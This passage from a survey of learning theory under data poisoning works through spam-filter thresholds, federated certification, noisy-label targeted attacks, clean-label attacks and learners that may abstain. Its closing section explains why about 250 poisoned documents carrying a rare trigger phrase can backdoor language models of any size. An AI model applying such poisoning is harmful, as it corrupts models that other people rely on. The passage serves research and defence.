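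When the bad examples come from five accounts, the provider wastes less data by keeping each account's examples together than by splitting by example, because the five accounts can then spoil at most five groups. With 17 groups of 11 users and 20 examples per user, at least 12 groups are untouched, and the middle cut-off meets the target with probability above 95%. This takes 3,740 examples, still about three times as many as the report rule needs, but the vote works for any kind of classifier.

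*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for federated learning that is stated as a number of malicious clients. A guarantee stated as a number of poisoned examples would be useless, because a single malicious client can poison any number of its own examples. The method assigns clients to groups by hashing their user IDs, which they can't change after registration. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, it guaranteed correct answers on 81% of test digits even if 100 clients were malicious.

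*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction requires m clean examples, no method can withstand more than order n/m bad examples in a dataset of n. Partition voting with the most data-efficient learner would then be optimal up to a constant factor. Thresholds fit the conjecture, since m is of order 1/ε and the pooled learner withstands order εn bad examples.

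### Predictions with a guarantee of correctness

A stable prediction can still be wrong. For example, a filter that delivers all mail makes the same predictions however much poison it receives, but it also delivers spam. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) sought a stronger guarantee in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. Each prediction comes with a corruption level, and the label is correct if the adversary stayed within that level and some classifier in the class fits the honest data.

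Their method is easy to run for thresholds. For a new message, it checks every cut-off that would deliver the message and counts the pooled examples each one contradicts. If every count is at least 150, the message is spam unless the adversary corrupted at least 150 examples. In the running example it can corrupt at most 100, so the message is spam. Counting contradicted agents instead of examples gives a similar guarantee. If every cut-off that would deliver the message contradicts at least six agents, and at most five are malicious, the message is spam.

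Messages close to θ* get no useful guarantee. Balcan and colleagues used the same label-reversing argument that limits learning under nasty noise to show that this is unavoidable when the adversary can replace examples. If 200 honest examples lie between θ* and some higher cut-off and the adversary reverses the labels of 100 of them, a learner cannot tell which cut-off is true, so it cannot guarantee the label of any message between the two. The same argument applies to cut-offs below θ*.

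The stretch without a guarantee therefore covers about 400 examples, 200 on each side. To guarantee its predictions on 99% of new mail against 100 replaced examples, the provider needs about 43,500 examples. The skipping rule needs about 22,500 to classify 99% of mail correctly against the same adversary, but the provider can't tell which messages it got right.

### Noisy labels make the knowledge valuable

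With noisy labels, the targeted adversary also knows the label that the next reader will give, and this knowledge lets it do great damage to a fixed filter.

Suppose every message has the same score, and honest users call it spam half the time. Without an attack, every filter is wrong 50% of the time. The provider collects 10,000 reports and follows the majority. The number of spam reports usually falls within 100 of 5,000. An adversary who can change 100 reports, or 1% of the data, can therefore tip the majority against the next reader's label and make the filter wrong about 98% of the time.

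Other reasonable deterministic rules are also vulnerable, because each must switch its answer at some point as the share of spam reports rises, and the adversary can exploit that point. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner can face an error of about twice the best possible. They also built a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best possible plus order dη, which is a weak guarantee when the best possible error is large.

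Earlier work left open whether randomness would help the learner. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, found that it does. The best excess error a randomised learner can achieve is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

The case of a single score shows why a square root appears. Let the provider mark the message as spam with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of spam reports rises from ½ − w to ½ + w. Changing a share η of the reports can then alter the probability by at most η/(2w). The gradual rise also has a cost without any attack, because the filter sometimes picks the less popular label. That cost is at most w/4. With plenty of data,

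excess error ≤ w/4 + η/(2w).

The best choice is w = √(2η), which limits the excess error to √(η/2). With 1% of reports corrupted, the excess error is at most about 7 percentage points, compared with 48 for the majority rule.

The lower bound uses this reasoning in reverse. A learner that does well without an attack must go from almost never predicting "spam" to almost always predicting it as the honest share changes by order √η. Its probability of predicting "spam" must therefore change by order √η over some stretch of width η within that range, and the adversary attacks there.

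For a general class, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a classifier at random, giving each a probability that falls exponentially as its error on the sample grows, so a few changed examples shift the probabilities only slightly. The constants in their theorem are loose. With d = 1, the upper bound guarantees an excess error below one half only if fewer than about one example in a million is bad. The single-score calculation is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect.

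The provider does not need to hide the random choice from the adversary. It can draw one number between 0 and 1 in advance and mark a message as spam if the number is below the calculated probability. An attack that moves this probability by three points changes the answer for only 3% of the numbers the provider might have drawn, so even an adversary who sees the number gains nothing on average.

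Substituting η = tb/n and solving for n gives order tb/ε² examples, compared with the order tb/ε that the ordinary attack added. In the single-score problem, 100 bad examples and a target of 1% require about 500,000 examples. So a targeted attacker gains nothing against the best simple rule when labels are exact, but can multiply the number of examples needed when labels are noisy.

Recording which agent sent each report should help here as well. The probability can then depend on how many agents vote "spam", with one vote each, rather than on the number of reports. With 100 reports per agent, a small change in honest opinion moves the share of votes about eight times as much as the share of reports, so a malicious vote has less effect. In a rough calculation for one score, with five malicious agents in 1,000, the excess error is 1.8%, compared with 5% for pooled reports. No published theorem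 seems to cover thresholds with many agents, noisy labels and a targeted adversary.

### Malicious agents who must label correctly

If the provider can verify labels, a malicious agent must label every message correctly but can still choose which messages to send. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. It provably achieves nothing against the smallest-positive rule.

A correctly labelled spam message scores at least θ*. The rule sets the cut-off at the lowest spam score in the data, so adding such a message can lower the cut-off towards θ* but never below it. Adding legitimate messages has no effect because the rule ignores them. Correctly labelled poison therefore never makes the filter misclassify a message that it would have classified correctly from the honest data alone.

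So 299 honest examples are enough, the same number as with clean data. This holds however many examples the malicious agents send, even if they outnumber the honest agents and know the test message. Their examples don't count toward the 299.

Any rule that fits all the data is fairly safe, even a badly chosen one. Its cut-off must lie between the highest-scoring legitimate message and the lowest-scoring spam message among the honest examples. With 473 honest examples, that gap contains at most 1% of new mail with probability 95%, and extra correctly labelled examples cannot widen it. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues made the same observation about thresholds in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021), and proved that any class of VC dimension 1 can be learned safely from 2 ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or 600 at the usual settings.

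Richer classes are more fragile, such as filters that mark scores between two cut-offs as spam. Suppose that no mail is actually spam. One rule that fits the data is to mark the widest gap between examples as spam. Its error is small, since with many examples even the widest gap contains little mail. But an attacker who wants to block a particular message can add correctly labelled legitimate mail to all the other gaps until the gap around that message is the widest. Nearly every message can be blocked this way. A rule that marks the narrowest interval containing all the spam examples doesn't have this weakness.

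Blum and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for linear classifiers with two or more features, no learning rule is safe against unlimited correctly labelled poison, however many honest examples it receives. Learning is possible if no data lie near the boundary, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

They also considered a limited number of bad examples. In terms of agents and caps, on the order of d·tb/ε honest examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. Checking the labels therefore eliminates the need for extra examples to counter malicious agents when learning thresholds, but barely reduces it for some richer classes.

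### Correct examples can mislead good algorithms

In those attacks the adversary knew the test message. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026), the adversary sees n honest examples and adds correctly labelled ones without knowing the test message, which is then drawn fresh from D.

Adding correctly labelled examples can raise the error even of algorithms that are optimal on clean data. The one-inclusion graph algorithm bases its predictions on what would happen if each example in turn were left out of the data. This works when the test message resembles the rest of the sample, but the added examples make it stand out. In one class of VC dimension 1, doubling the sample with correctly labelled examples raised the algorithm's expected error to a quarter.

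Adding correctly labelled examples does less harm to majority votes. A constant number of them is enough to restore the last logarithmic factor in the sample complexity, which Hanneke's 2015 learner had removed for clean data. But every learner that fits all the examples keeps an expected error of order d log(n/d)/n, no matter how many correct examples the adversary adds.

Larsen and colleagues leave open whether some learner can always achieve the clean rate of d/n. The smallest-positive rule does so for thresholds, with an expected error of at most 1/(n + 1). The one-inclusion graph algorithm achieves the clean rate for general classes if the adversary must choose its additions without seeing the honest examples.

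### Learners that may decline to answer

Filtering mail as it arrives is a harder version of the problem, because the adversary can choose some of the messages that the filter must classify. Thresholds on the real line are then not learnable in the usual sense. The adversary can keep sending messages from the interval where the cut-off could still lie, so a filter that must classify every message can keep making mistakes forever.

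*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model in which the learner may abstain. Abstaining is penalised only if the message came from D and not from the adversary, while wrong answers always count as errors. Every label is correct, and the learner never finds out which messages the adversary chose.

For thresholds, a simple rule makes no mistakes. It abstains when a message scores between the highest legitimate and the lowest spam message seen so far, and then learns the label. Outside this gap, the label is certain. The adversary's messages can only narrow the gap, so the i-th genuine message can cause an abstention only if it is closer to θ* than all earlier genuine messages on its side. At most two of the first i genuine messages are the closest on their side, and genuine messages arrive in random order, so the i-th is one of them with probability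 at most 2/i. Over a million genuine messages, this adds up to fewer than 28 abstentions on average.

In February 2026, Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension when the learner does not know D, provided the adversary fixes its messages in advance. The method's combined error (mistakes plus abstentions) grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T messages. In the same month, Edelman and Goel's *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* proved that a combined error of order √T is unavoidable for some classes of VC dimension 1. It also gave a method for linear classifiers with two features whose combined error grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Without abstention, these classifiers are not learnable under clean-label attacks.

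Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 with *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. If D is unknown and the adversary commits in advance, the best balance between mistakes and penalised abstentions is of order √(dT). If the learner knows D, it can keep to order d log T mistakes and at most two penalised abstentions on average, even against an adversary who adapts. For a million messages and d = 1, the bound on mistakes is 48.

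Thresholds need only 28 abstentions, while another class with d = 1 needs order √T, or about 1,000, because every example on a line helps to narrow the same gap. The lower bound for the other class uses classifiers that mark one path down a tree, where learning about one level helps little with the next. At each level, a learner that has not yet seen which branch continues the path takes a small risk with every answer. The adversary presents about √T levels with about √T messages each, and only one level contains genuine mail. A learner that always answers makes about one mistake per level. A learner that always abstains does so on about √T genuine messages, since it can't tell which level is genuine.

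### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

A fixed number of bad examples does less damage to a threshold as n grows, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack language models of every size they tested. The same number probably suffices at every size because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase.

To control a region that contains a share q of the honest data, an attacker has to outweigh about qn honest examples. For any fixed q above zero, 100 bad examples are therefore too few once n is large enough. If q is zero, no honest data fall in the region, so a larger sample doesn't help.

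The same thing can happen with a threshold. Suppose all legitimate mail scores below 60 and all spam above 70. Minimum disagreement can put the cut-off anywhere in the gap, so a single report on a message with score 65 determines how the filter treats that score, however many honest messages it has learned from. The filter's average error is still zero, but an attacker who submits that report and later sends messages with score 65 controls whether they get through.

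The trigger phrase in the language-model study corresponds to that score. If a phrase occurred naturally in one document in a billion, it would appear on average 0.01 times in a collection of ten million documents and 0.2 times in one 20 times as large, so neither collection would be likely to contain it.

The threshold argument does not explain the number 250. One report is enough to determine the labels on a stretch of the line that has no other data, but a language model seems to need many repetitions to learn an association, and 100 documents were too few. The argument could be tested by using as the trigger an ordinary phrase that appears in a fixed share of clean documents, followed by harmless text. The number of poisoned documents needed should then grow with the size of the training set.
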